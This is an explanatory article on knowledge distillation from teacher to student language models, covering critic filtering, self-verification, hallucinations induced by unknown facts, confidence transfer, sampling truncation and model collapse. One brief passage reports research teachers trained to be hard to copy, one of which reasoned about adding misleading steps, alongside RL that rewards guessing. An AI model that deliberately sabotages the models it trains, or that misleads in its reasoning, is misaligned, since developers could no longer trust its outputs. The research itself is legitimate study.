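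The identity of the teacher also weakens the claim. West and colleagues describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which fits the largest GPT-3 model. But a smaller GPT-3 model, Curie, wrote the inferences for the corpus, and the test used "the same generation method", which implies that Curie wrote the test inferences too. The teacher also had only ten examples in its prompt, whereas the student had trained on millions of triples. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a specialised student wrote better inferences than the smaller GPT-3 model sampled with a short prompt.

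### How the critic works

To train the critic, West and colleagues picked 10,000 of GPT-3's triples at random and had one person rate each. They used 8,000 ratings for training and split the rest between tuning and testing. The critic started from RoBERTa-Large, an existing language model, which they had first trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scores how likely a person is to accept a new triple.

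In mathematical terms, the critic changes the distribution that the student learns. Let *A*(*k*) be 1 if a statement is acceptable and 0 if not. The filtered teacher is

$$P(k \mid q) \;\propto\; P_T(k \mid q)\cdot A(k)$$

West and colleagues call this a product of experts, because a statement is kept only if both the teacher and the critic support it. When the teacher writes "Cows lay eggs" 10% of the time, rejecting that statement raises "Cows produce milk" from 70% to 78% and "Cows are mammals" from 20% to 22%, so the total is still 100%. A student that matches the new distribution never writes that cows lay eggs.

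In practice the critic gives each triple a score rather than a yes or no, and developers choose how many of the lowest-scoring triples to discard. The first four columns below show the results at five cutoffs, in millions of triples. The last two columns give the size of each corpus multiplied by the raters' percentages.

| Triples kept | Distinct triples kept | Acceptance | Rejection | Acceptable triples | Unacceptable triples |
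|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4.38 | 78.5% | 18.7% | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 5.1 | 3.68 | 88.4% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.4 | 3.25 | 91.5% | 6.8% | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 2.33 | 95.3% | 3.8% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 2.4 | 0.07 |

Light filtering, which dropped the worst fifth of the corpus, removed about 0.7 million unacceptable triples and about 0.6 million acceptable ones. Stricter filtering, from 5.1 to 2.5 million triples, removed only another 0.4 million unacceptable triples but 2.1 million acceptable ones, or about five acceptable triples for each unacceptable one. The students still improved at the strictest cutoff, so on this test removing the errors helped more than losing the acceptable triples hurt.

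Filtering with the critic raised the share of triples with distinct wording from 68% in the full corpus to 80% in the most strictly filtered one. West and colleagues had expected the critic to favour safe, similar statements. They suggest that GPT-3 may fall back on stock sentence patterns when it writes nonsense, so removing nonsense also removes repetition. The number of distinct triples still fell by more than half.

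They also tested what the critic had learned by hiding parts of each triple from it. On a measure of how well it ranked good triples above bad ones, random guessing scores 79.3, a critic given only the event scored 86.2, one given both halves but unable to relate them scored 87.1, and the full critic scored 94.0. About half of the critic's improvement over random guessing therefore comes from detecting awkward phrases, and the rest from detecting when two sensible phrases do not fit together.

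### Why corpus accuracy can mislead

A critic can remove a teacher's repeated mistakes, which extra samples cannot, because it brings in information from outside the teacher. In the worked example, suppose a critic removes the repeated wrong answer on half of the questions where it occurs and leaves every scattered mistake in place. The filtered corpus is only 60% correct, barely better than before, but the student that gives the most likely answer now scores 90%. A different critic that removes every scattered mistake and misses all the repeated ones makes the corpus 82% correct, but its student still scores 80%, the same as with no filter.

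This assumes many samples per question. With only one or two, scattered mistakes matter as well, and removing them would help. Still, two filters can produce the same acceptance rate and very different students. To predict which filter will help more, a developer would need to know how many of the remaining mistakes repeat, which West and colleagues' ratings of separate triples do not measure.

West and colleagues found that filtering by the teacher's own confidence, measured as the probability GPT-3 assigned to its text, worked much worse than filtering with the critic. This would be expected if some of GPT-3's mistakes are systematic, because a model gives high probability to the mistakes it often makes.

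A misconception that the raters share would get past the critic too. The students' scores wouldn't reveal it either, because the researchers used the same kind of rating for the critic and the students.

Filtering can make a weaker teacher more useful. With a critic trained on 1,400 ratings for each source, keeping the best 30% of triples raised acceptance from 64.7% to 92.2% for T5-11B and from 71.7% to 87.8% for GPT-J. At the same cutoff, GPT-3's smaller model and the human corpus both reached 90.0%. Each test set had only 300 triples, so each filtered figure is based on 90 triples and the differences between them mean little. The similar results suggest that a developer could use a cheap teacher, generate more text and discard more of it.

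### Models that filter their own output

Newer filters often use language models as judges in place of human ratings. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took this to its limit by having one model act as teacher, critic and student. They used Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and gave them questions in mathematics, science and programming without answers. For each question the model wrote up to eight solutions and then put each solution through three checks:

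- It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question.
- It looked for errors of fact and logic.
- It judged whether the final answer was correct.

In the strictest setting, the model repeated each check five times and kept a solution only if all fifteen verdicts were favourable. It then trained on those solutions.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved on every test. Its score on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 59.3% to 69.3%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions from 50.8% to 60.4%. On programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while the best versions trained on filtered solutions from the same source gained 4.2 and 6.7 points on two tests.

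The form of the check mattered as well as its strictness. Lee and Liang compared the three-part check with a single prompt asking whether the solution was correct, repeating each five times. The three-part check gave an average gain of 8.4 points on two mathematics tests, compared with 4.9 for the single prompt.

Repeating a check protects against the judge's random mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves a bad solution half the time, and each verdict is independent, the solution has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. Repetition doesn't help if the judge approves the solution every time because it shares the misunderstanding that produced it. Lee and Liang acknowledge that self-verification can accept incorrect solutions and reinforce a model's systematic mistakes. Their gains show that Qwen3 was often better at judging solutions than writing them, at least on these questions. The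 smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained less and fell from 12.3% to 11.4% on one science test, which may mean that it was too weak to judge its own work reliably.

### What filters throw away

Strict filters also reject good text. If Lee and Liang's judge approved a correct solution 95% of the time on each verdict, and the verdicts were independent, only 46% of correct solutions would survive all fifteen. On an easy question, which the model gets right 60% of the time, eight attempts would have a 93% chance of including at least one correct solution that survives. On a hard question, which the model gets right 5% of the time, the chance would be only 17%. The filtered set would then keep most easy questions and lose most hard ones, even though the judge approves correct solutions at the same rate for both.

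These percentages are only an illustration, and Lee and Liang did not measure which questions disappeared. They found that strict checks with few attempts per question left too little text to train on, and that more attempts made strict checks more useful. Their best result in mathematics came from eight attempts and five repetitions. More attempts would also keep some hard questions from being removed, but would require more calls to the model. Checking one candidate at the strictest setting can take up to twenty calls, because the first check takes two calls each time.

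West and colleagues' critic offers more direct evidence about rare material. They trained it only to separate accepted triples from all others, so it treated triples too unfamiliar for raters to judge the same way as nonsense. Raters could not judge 2.8% of triples in the full corpus, compared with 0.8% in the most strictly filtered version. The strictest filtering therefore discarded about nine in ten of the triples that raters could not judge, compared with about six in ten overall. The nine-in-ten estimate is rough, because 0.8% of the thousand or so rated triples is only about eight.

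Some of those triples were probably meaningless, but others may have been true statements about things most people never encounter, which a specialist would want to keep. The student's test could not detect this loss because it used everyday events from the human corpus and ordinary raters. In a field such as medicine, untrained raters would find a larger share of true statements unfamiliar, so a critic built the same way could wrongly remove more of them.

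### Do invented facts pass to the student?

Filters miss some false statements, and researchers often assert that students then repeat them. *It's All Training* (2026), which introduced the synthetic training corpus SYNTH, states that when a teacher model writes study material without checking it against a source, its hallucinations (invented facts) pass to the student. SYNTH uses grounded generation to avoid this problem.

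The paper does not itself measure the spread of errors from teacher to student. Its experiments compare students trained on SYNTH with students trained on human-written web text and Wikipedia, and none was trained on ungrounded teacher text. For the claim that errors spread this way, it cites two 2025 studies, Zhu and colleagues' *Enhancing LLM knowledge learning through generalization* and *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. The second study was first released in 2024, and its experiments address a different question.

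In that study, the researchers had GPT-4 write material about things that do not exist, including biographies of made-up people, to test how training on new facts affects a model's accuracy on real ones. A model trained on this material in the ordinary way did worst in their main comparison, so the training did do harm. But GPT-4 invented the material on request rather than trying to tell the truth and failing, so the result does not show how often a student repeats its teacher's own mistakes.

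The same researchers then had the model learn the invented facts before the main training. This made the model trained on fiction more accurate on real subjects than the rival models trained on real data. If falsehood alone had caused the damage, learning the invented facts first should not have removed it. The more likely cause is that ordinary training had required the model to state facts it did not know, which can happen even when every fact is true.

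## Facts that the student model does not already know

Training a student model on facts it has no basis for pushes it to state confidently what it could only guess, and this behaviour can spread to other questions.

### One known fact and one unknown fact

Suppose a teacher writes correct answers to two questions. The answer to "Who founded Science of Mind?" is Ernest Holmes, which the student already knows. The answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County, in Minnesota, and the student has no idea. The chance that the student writes the right answer is the chance that it answers at all, instead of writing "I don't know", multiplied by the chance that its answer is right:

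$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{answers})$$

Suppose the student answers the Holmes question 95% of the time and is right in 95% of those cases. It answers the Benedict question only 40% of the time, and when it does, it picks one of 400 counties at random.

| Question | Chance of the right answer | Loss | Loss if the student always answered | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
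| Holmes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Benedict | 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.99 | 0.92 |

The student can reduce its loss on Benedict by 0.92 just by never writing "I don't know", although its guesses would still be wrong 399 times in 400. The same change reduces its loss on Holmes by only 0.05. Memorising the county would reduce the loss far more, but it takes many repetitions and helps with only one question. A stronger tendency to answer can affect every question, because the student uses the same parameters for all of them.

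### Measuring what a model knows

Researchers had suggested this mechanism by 2023, but testing it requires a way to tell which facts a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised one for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

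| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

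The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model on each for up to 50 passes. They tested it on questions outside the training set, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple equation described the pattern well:

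$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.1% when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. In an actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

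The model got worse even at facts it had known well. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point, but only 55.8% by the end of training. It also got worse at types of fact that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming who founded a company. The equation for these other types had smaller coefficients, 3.2 and −3.0, but an even closer fit.

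### What later experiments changed

Newer models show the same effect. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when they trained the model on known facts alone.

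Kaplan and colleagues explain the harm differently. They compared two kinds of invented place, each with a made-up location. Some had names recombined from real city names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a learned habit of guessing, both kinds should cause it. With a million invented places, the city-like names lowered the model's score on real facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan there too.

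Accuracy fell less when the names looked less like city names. With 10,000 places, it fell by 10.3 points for fully city-like names, 7.2 with one piece of each name replaced by random characters, 3.8 with two pieces replaced, and 2.1 for random identifiers. This is good evidence for interference, but it does not rule out learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a random code. The test also counted only correct answers, so it could not show whether the model had become less likely to answer "I don't know".

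Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured how often a model declined to answer before and after training on new facts. Before training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 3,189 of about 21,000 questions (roughly 15%), with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". Training it on one fact it didn't know cut refusals to 758, and training it on ten unknown facts cut them to zero. But training it on one unknown fact and ten known ones also cut refusals to zero. Much of the drop may therefore come from training data in which every question gets an answer, whether or not the fact is new.

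Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that unknown facts can do harm early in training. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject of study, and taught a Qwen model about most of them before the main training. When they made all the training facts of one type unknown, such as everyone's university, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even though they trained for only three passes through the data by default. The harm was much smaller when the training data included some known facts of the same type. Stopping early is therefore less reliable protection than the 2024 results suggested, especially if a teacher covers a subject the student knows nothing about.

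The harm also spread mainly to text with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts and tested it on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 to 18.8 points on versions with similar wording and by 5.9 to 6.7 points on versions with different wording. It made little difference whether the versions kept the same meaning. This could matter for teacher-written text, which tends to reuse stock phrases.

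### Teacher quality or a gap in knowledge

All the facts in the 2024 experiment came from Wikidata, so gold knowledge caused the harm with no teacher model involved. The question for distillation is how much worse a student performs because its teacher knows more than it does.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with two versions of Meta's LLaMA, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers replaced every answer that did not match the answer key with "I don't know". They then trained one copy of the smaller model on its own edited answers and another on the larger model's. Because the wrong answers had been replaced, the teacher's mistakes could not explain a difference between the two students.

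They tested both students on about 17,500 new questions after each of the first five training passes. The averages over the five tests are as follows.

| Source of the training answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own model | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The larger model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

The student taught by the larger model gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the student taught by its own model. It also gave more right answers, and both counts rose by about 787, so in effect it attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 84%, compared with 91% for the other student. A user who wants as many right answers as possible might still prefer it, but one who must act on the answers might not.

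This result is evidence that a gap in knowledge is enough to cause harm. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the larger model's training set also contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and the student may have copied that lower rate. A better teacher could make the problem worse, since it knows more facts that the student doesn't. The same gap may partly explain why small models that imitated ChatGPT became less accurate about facts.

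A fact that a teacher invents is almost certainly new to the student, so training on it both teaches a falsehood and has the effects of training on an unknown fact. None of these studies separates the harm caused by falsehood from the harm caused by unfamiliarity within one experiment. Researchers could do this by training copies of a student on four sets of statements: true and known to the student, true and unknown, false but familiar (common misconceptions), and false and unknown.

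### How a teacher's confidence passes to the student

A student can also learn its teacher's level of certainty without the knowledge behind it, which is easiest to see when the teacher has extra information. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The teacher was the same model as the student, but its prompt also contained help such as the correct solution. When the teacher has the solution, it gives a high score to a stated confidence near 100%, and the student learns to state the same confidence when it is given only the question.

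On science questions, one version of this training raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. Accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between them narrowed from 59 points to 48. The model was already severely overconfident and became somewhat less so in this case, although Zhang and colleagues describe the training as trapping models in severe overconfidence. Their remedy is to have the student answer each question several times and train it to state its success rate as its confidence, which requires some way to check the answers. The student's stated confidence then fell to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy.

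Students also copy overconfidence from teachers that have no extra information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares students that learned to state confidence from different sources. One learned from the confidence that the original model, Qwen3-14B, stated in words, and another from a probe that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. In the quarter of cases where Qwen3-14B's stated confidence exceeded the probe's estimate by the most, the first student was 0.59 away from the probe on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second stayed within 0.16.

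Less is known about agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers have largely not tested whether accurate confidence estimates carry over to smaller student agents. An estimate tuned on the teacher may be too optimistic for the student, which will get stuck in situations that the teacher could handle.

### Teachers that students cannot copy

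Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, looked at what goes wrong in failed students, and produced the failures deliberately. They first retrained two teachers, Gemma-3-12B from Google and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward for a teacher's text was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,D(\text{teacher},\text{original}) + \eta\,D(\text{teacher},\text{small model})$$

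*R*<sub>task</sub> rewards correct answers, and each *D* measures how far apart two models' outputs are. The β term keeps the teacher close to its original version. When η is −1, the teacher gets more reward for staying close to a small model, which should make it easier to copy. When η is +1, it gets more reward for moving away from the small model. The researchers then trained smaller students by on-policy distillation and measured their accuracy.

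| Teacher | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-1.7B, commonsense | Gemma-3-4B, maths | Gemma-3-4B, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 52.6% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary | 50.2% | 74.0% | 49.5% | 70.5% |
| Easy to copy | 61.5% | 79.2% | 52.3% | 71.0% |
| Hard to copy | 21.5% | 26.3% | 16.5% | 27.6% |

The hard-to-copy teachers badly damaged their students' performance, but were slightly better at maths than the original teachers (64.9% against 63.9% for Gemma). A teacher's own score therefore does not guarantee that its students will learn well. The damage also extended beyond maths. Students of teachers retrained only on maths scored 8.8% (Gemma) and 6.5% (Qwen) on five-choice commonsense questions, where random guessing would score 20%.

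Zhan and colleagues then examined questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. They describe three types of failure:

- **Confident invention.** The student wrote fluent but false answers, mostly to questions that depend on recalling facts. On one difficult knowledge test, at least one of the Qwen student's 16 attempts was right on 38% of questions, but its most common answer was right on only 8%.
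- **Needless rechecking.** The student reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and changed to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.
- **Breakdown of the text.** The student repeated words or phrases and sometimes drifted from the required answer format.

To explain the inventions, they hypothesise that earlier reinforcement learning rewarded teachers for guessing, and that distillation passed this tendency on to students. Their failure analysis covers only students of hard-to-copy teachers, and those teachers behave strangely. In one sample, the hard-to-copy Qwen teacher solved a simple problem about selling eggs while its reasoning discussed adding misleading steps. The analysis gives examples of what failures can look like, but doesn't measure how often ordinary distillation causes them.

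In a separate measurement of ordinary teachers, Zhan and colleagues had student models write both right and wrong solutions to the same questions, then checked which the teacher's scores favoured. Qwen3-8B favoured the wrong solution on 36% of maths questions and 60% of graduate-level knowledge questions. The much larger Qwen3-32B did so on 66% of the knowledge questions. A teacher can therefore reinforce a student's mistakes even when it would usually answer better than the student.

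The proposed remedy is to use the easy-to-copy teachers. Their students did best in the table, but these teachers had also become more accurate, so the narrower gap may not explain all of the gain. Retraining the Qwen teacher took 141.5 hours of computing on one high-end chip, compared with 196.8 hours for a single on-policy distillation run. The remedy requires access to the teacher's parameters.

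### Leaving out unknown facts

The simplest remedy is to remove facts that the student does not know. In the 2024 experiment, this prevented most of the decline from long training and barely reduced performance when training stopped at the best point. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, matching its instruction-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

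A filter should not keep only the facts that the student knows best. Training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, because it taught the model to retrieve facts that it knew less well. Sorting facts by how well the student knows them also takes a lot of computation, at 170 answers per question, and is much harder for long documents, where one paragraph can contain both known and unknown facts.

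Two alternatives avoid sorting every fact into known or unknown. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between words. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on facts it had known, compared with 78% after ordinary training. Dang and colleagues saved a small set of known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

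### Teaching the student to express doubt

Filtering does not teach the student how to handle unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept the unknown questions and changed their answers to "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered everything and got 43.0% right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. Longer training reduced the ordinary model's accuracy, but it did not reduce the new model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

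Developers have to apply these labels separately for each student, because the right label for a smaller student may be "I don't know" even when a larger one can answer the question. The teacher's own uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to the right label.

### Training on probabilities

Training on soft labels, the teacher's own probabilities, may make a student less overconfident. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) call this smoothed knowledge distillation in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*. They added soft labels to ordinary training on an instruction dataset for students from three model families, then checked whether the students' news summaries were consistent with the articles. On single-sentence BBC summaries, the consistent share rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama-2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen-2.5.

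These gains are small, about as large as the variation between training runs, and another measure of accuracy fell slightly for Llama-2. The test also measured faithfulness to a supplied article, not recall of facts. Soft labels are unlikely to solve the Benedict problem, because they reflect the teacher's uncertainty rather than the student's. A teacher that knows the answer might give "Hubbard" a probability of 0.97, and the student would then receive almost the same signal as from the plain text.

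Distillation may achieve little when the teacher is unsure. In *Distilling What Matters* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student had a median gain of 4% where its teacher was accurate and 0.5% where the teacher was uncertain. The paper's method skips training updates when the teacher is less reliable than the student.

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with probabilities from the student itself. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on known and unknown facts together while penalising the model for drifting from the frozen copy's probabilities. Accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 without the penalty, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. When they repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4,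 and the quality of the model's general answers did not suffer.

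## What the teacher leaves out

A teacher can write only true statements that suit the student and still produce a poor training set, because the set covers too little. Suppose a teacher writes 10,000 correct statements about farm animals, all about cows, pigs and chickens. A person checking them one by one will accept every statement, and so will a critic trained on that person's judgements. Neither check will reveal that goats are missing, because both cover only the statements the teacher wrote.

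To find such a gap, developers have to compare the whole set with something outside it, such as a list of farm animals or a corpus that people wrote. West and colleagues could tell that GPT-3 drew on a narrow stock of feelings only because they could also count the feelings in the human corpus. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) tests an automatic check on whole sets. The researchers had a model write variants of school maths problems from GSM8K, a human-written collection, starting from either few or many of them. Even a large set grown from one problem contains only versions of that problem. The diversity score for each set correlated with how well a small Llama model trained on it did on GSM8K.

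### How truncated sampling removes answers

Some gaps reflect what the teacher does not know, but developers create others when they sample from it. Nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, dates from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). That paper argued that the least likely words in a model's distribution form an unreliable tail, and that cutting it off gives better text. If *S*<sub>p</sub> is the set of options that survive a cutoff *p*, their rescaled probabilities are

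$$P_p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \in S_p} P(y')} \quad \text{for } y \in S_p$$

Suppose a question has six true answers, and the teacher gives them the probabilities in the first row.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After a cutoff of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a cutoff of 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

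A cutoff of 0.5 keeps only answers A and B, because A alone falls short of 0.5 and the two together reach 0.60. It removes the other four answers, which held 40% of the probability, and drawing more samples does not bring them back. Answer F would appear about 500 times in 10,000 draws from the full distribution, but never in truncated draws. If answers C to F were false instead, the same cutoff would raise the accuracy of the training set from 60% to 100%. Whether truncation helps therefore depends on whether the answers it removes are true.

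In practice, sampling applies the rule to each token rather than to whole answers, so the answers it keeps are not always the most likely ones. If C, D and E all begin with the same word, that word has a probability of 0.35, which is higher than that of B's first word. A cutoff of 0.5 then keeps the first word of A and the shared word, and drops B, although B is the second most likely answer. A long answer also has to pass the cutoff at every token, so one unusual word is enough to exclude it.

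Training on soft labels can leave a similar gap, because developers often keep only the teacher's *k* most probable tokens at each position. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that this discards the correct next token when it is too rare to be in the top *k*. The loss also affects common tokens. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), a student learned from the teacher's top 256 tokens, and the probability it placed outside that set went mainly to common word fragments, such as "re" and "un", which can begin many different words.

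Distillation can help most on difficult cases. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students that learned from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining improved by about 4–12% on the hardest tokens and 0–1% on the easiest. When a weak teacher had too much influence on training, performance fell most on the hard tokens.

### Coverage traded for precision

Developers can also make a teacher's output less varied by lowering the sampling temperature, which shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. Cha and Cho studied what a student gains and loses as its teacher's entropy falls in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025).

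They began with a simulation in which the "language" was a scatter of points in eight separate clusters. The student could learn only a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud. When it trained directly on the points, it placed its cloud in the middle of the clusters, where there were almost no points. The teacher had four clouds, each covering about two clusters, with weights of 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. Cha and Cho sharpened these weights with a parameter β:

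$$\alpha_k(\beta) = \frac{\alpha_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j \alpha_j^{\beta}}$$

At β = 1 the weights don't change. At β = 2 the largest weight rises from 0.33 to about 0.42 and the smallest falls from 0.15 to about 0.09. The simulation used β = 100, so nearly every sample came from the largest cloud. A student trained on those samples covered only about three of the eight clusters.

Cha and Cho measured both students on precision and recall. Precision is the average log-probability of the student's samples under the true distribution, so it is high when those samples are plausible. Recall is the average log-probability of true samples under the student's distribution, so it is high when the student covers the whole true distribution. For both, values closer to zero are better. The directly trained student had a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64, while the distilled student had −0.70 and −42.45.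 The distilled student's samples were far more plausible, but it gave almost no probability to most real points.

The language-model test used three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, represented the true distribution and generated 10 million texts. A 360-million-parameter teacher trained on those texts, then generated 10 million of its own at each of four temperatures. Each 135-million-parameter student trained on one set.

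| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the largest model | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Written by the teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

Precision improved and recall worsened at every step. Because recall is an average, a small drop can hide the complete loss of a rare subject. If one subject made up 1% of the true text and the student's log-probability for it fell by 20, recall would fall by only 0.2. Precision can also overstate quality, because a model that repeated one very likely sentence would score well. Cha and Cho tested only pretraining from scratch and did not test the students on tasks. They argue that losing recall to gain precision is worthwhile for uses such as following instructions, where the quality of each answer matters more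 than variety.

### Searching for the gaps

Gholami, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *GOLD*, tried to find and fill gaps while the teacher was still writing. Their teacher was LLaMA2-7B and their student was T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. Both are old models now. For each task, the researchers supplied a description and three real examples, then repeated five steps:

1. The teacher writes a small batch of training examples, and the student trains on it.
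2. The teacher receives that batch in its prompt and writes a second one that should differ clearly in topic or style.
3. A program gives each new example an energy score, which estimates how unfamiliar it is to the student.
4. The program discards the most familiar half of the examples. It also discards the strangest fifth, which may be garbled.
5. The remaining two or three examples go into the prompt for the next training batch.

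For a classification task, the energy of an example *x* is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)}$$

where *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the raw score that the student gives to class *c*. If a student scores two classes at 5 and 0, the energy is about −5.0. If it scores them at 0.5 and 0.2, the energy is about −1.1, and the higher value marks the example as less familiar. The calculation does not use the teacher's label, so a wrong label cannot distort it.

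Wrong labels can still harm training. The ordinary loss becomes very large when the student gives a label almost no probability, which often happens when the label is wrong. Gholami and colleagues therefore gave that loss a weight of 0.1 and added a reversed version, which penalises such disagreements less severely, with a weight of 1.

The teacher wrote 3,000 examples for each of ten tasks. On the six classification tasks, GOLD's students averaged 67.1%, compared with 63.4% for ZeroGen, the best of three earlier methods that also needed no human dataset. The student scored 61.6% before this training, and the teacher scored 52.3% answering the questions itself. Training the student on the full human datasets raised its score to 78.3%, so GOLD achieved about a third of that improvement. On the other four tasks, GOLD beat all three earlier methods on three, by no more than 1.3 points, and came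 second on arithmetic word problems. T5 had already trained on real data for most of the ten tasks, which gave every method a high starting point.

A separate test measures how much the feedback contributed. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and RTE, and whether a sentence answers a question in QNLI. SVAMP contains the arithmetic problems.

| Method | MNLI | QNLI | SVAMP | RTE |
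|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 55.4% | 90.6% | 20.0% | 67.1% |
| With feedback only | 59.5% | 91.4% | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| With the modified loss only | 59.1% | 91.0% | 17.3% | 63.1% |
| With both (GOLD) | 62.5% | 91.7% | 25.3% | 69.6% |

Feedback raised the score on all four tasks by 0.7 to 8.0 points with either loss. This suggests filling gaps helped, although Gholami and colleagues did not score rare cases separately.

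A simpler way to get variety is to raise the temperature, as the rival method Prompt2Model did. On most of the tasks compared, it produced more varied wording than GOLD, but its labels were much worse. GPT-4 judged 38.6% of its QNLI labels and 59% of its RTE labels correct, compared with 80.3% and 72.1% for GOLD. A high temperature makes rare mistakes more likely along with rare answers. GOLD is limited too, because the teacher also writes the batch that is meant to be different. The method can elicit things the teacher knows but seldom writes, but not subjects the teacher knows nothing about.

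### Repeated rounds of training

Omissions can accumulate when each new model trains on text from the one before. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that rare kinds of content disappear over successive generations, an effect they called model collapse. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models the team trained this way tended to repeat phrases.

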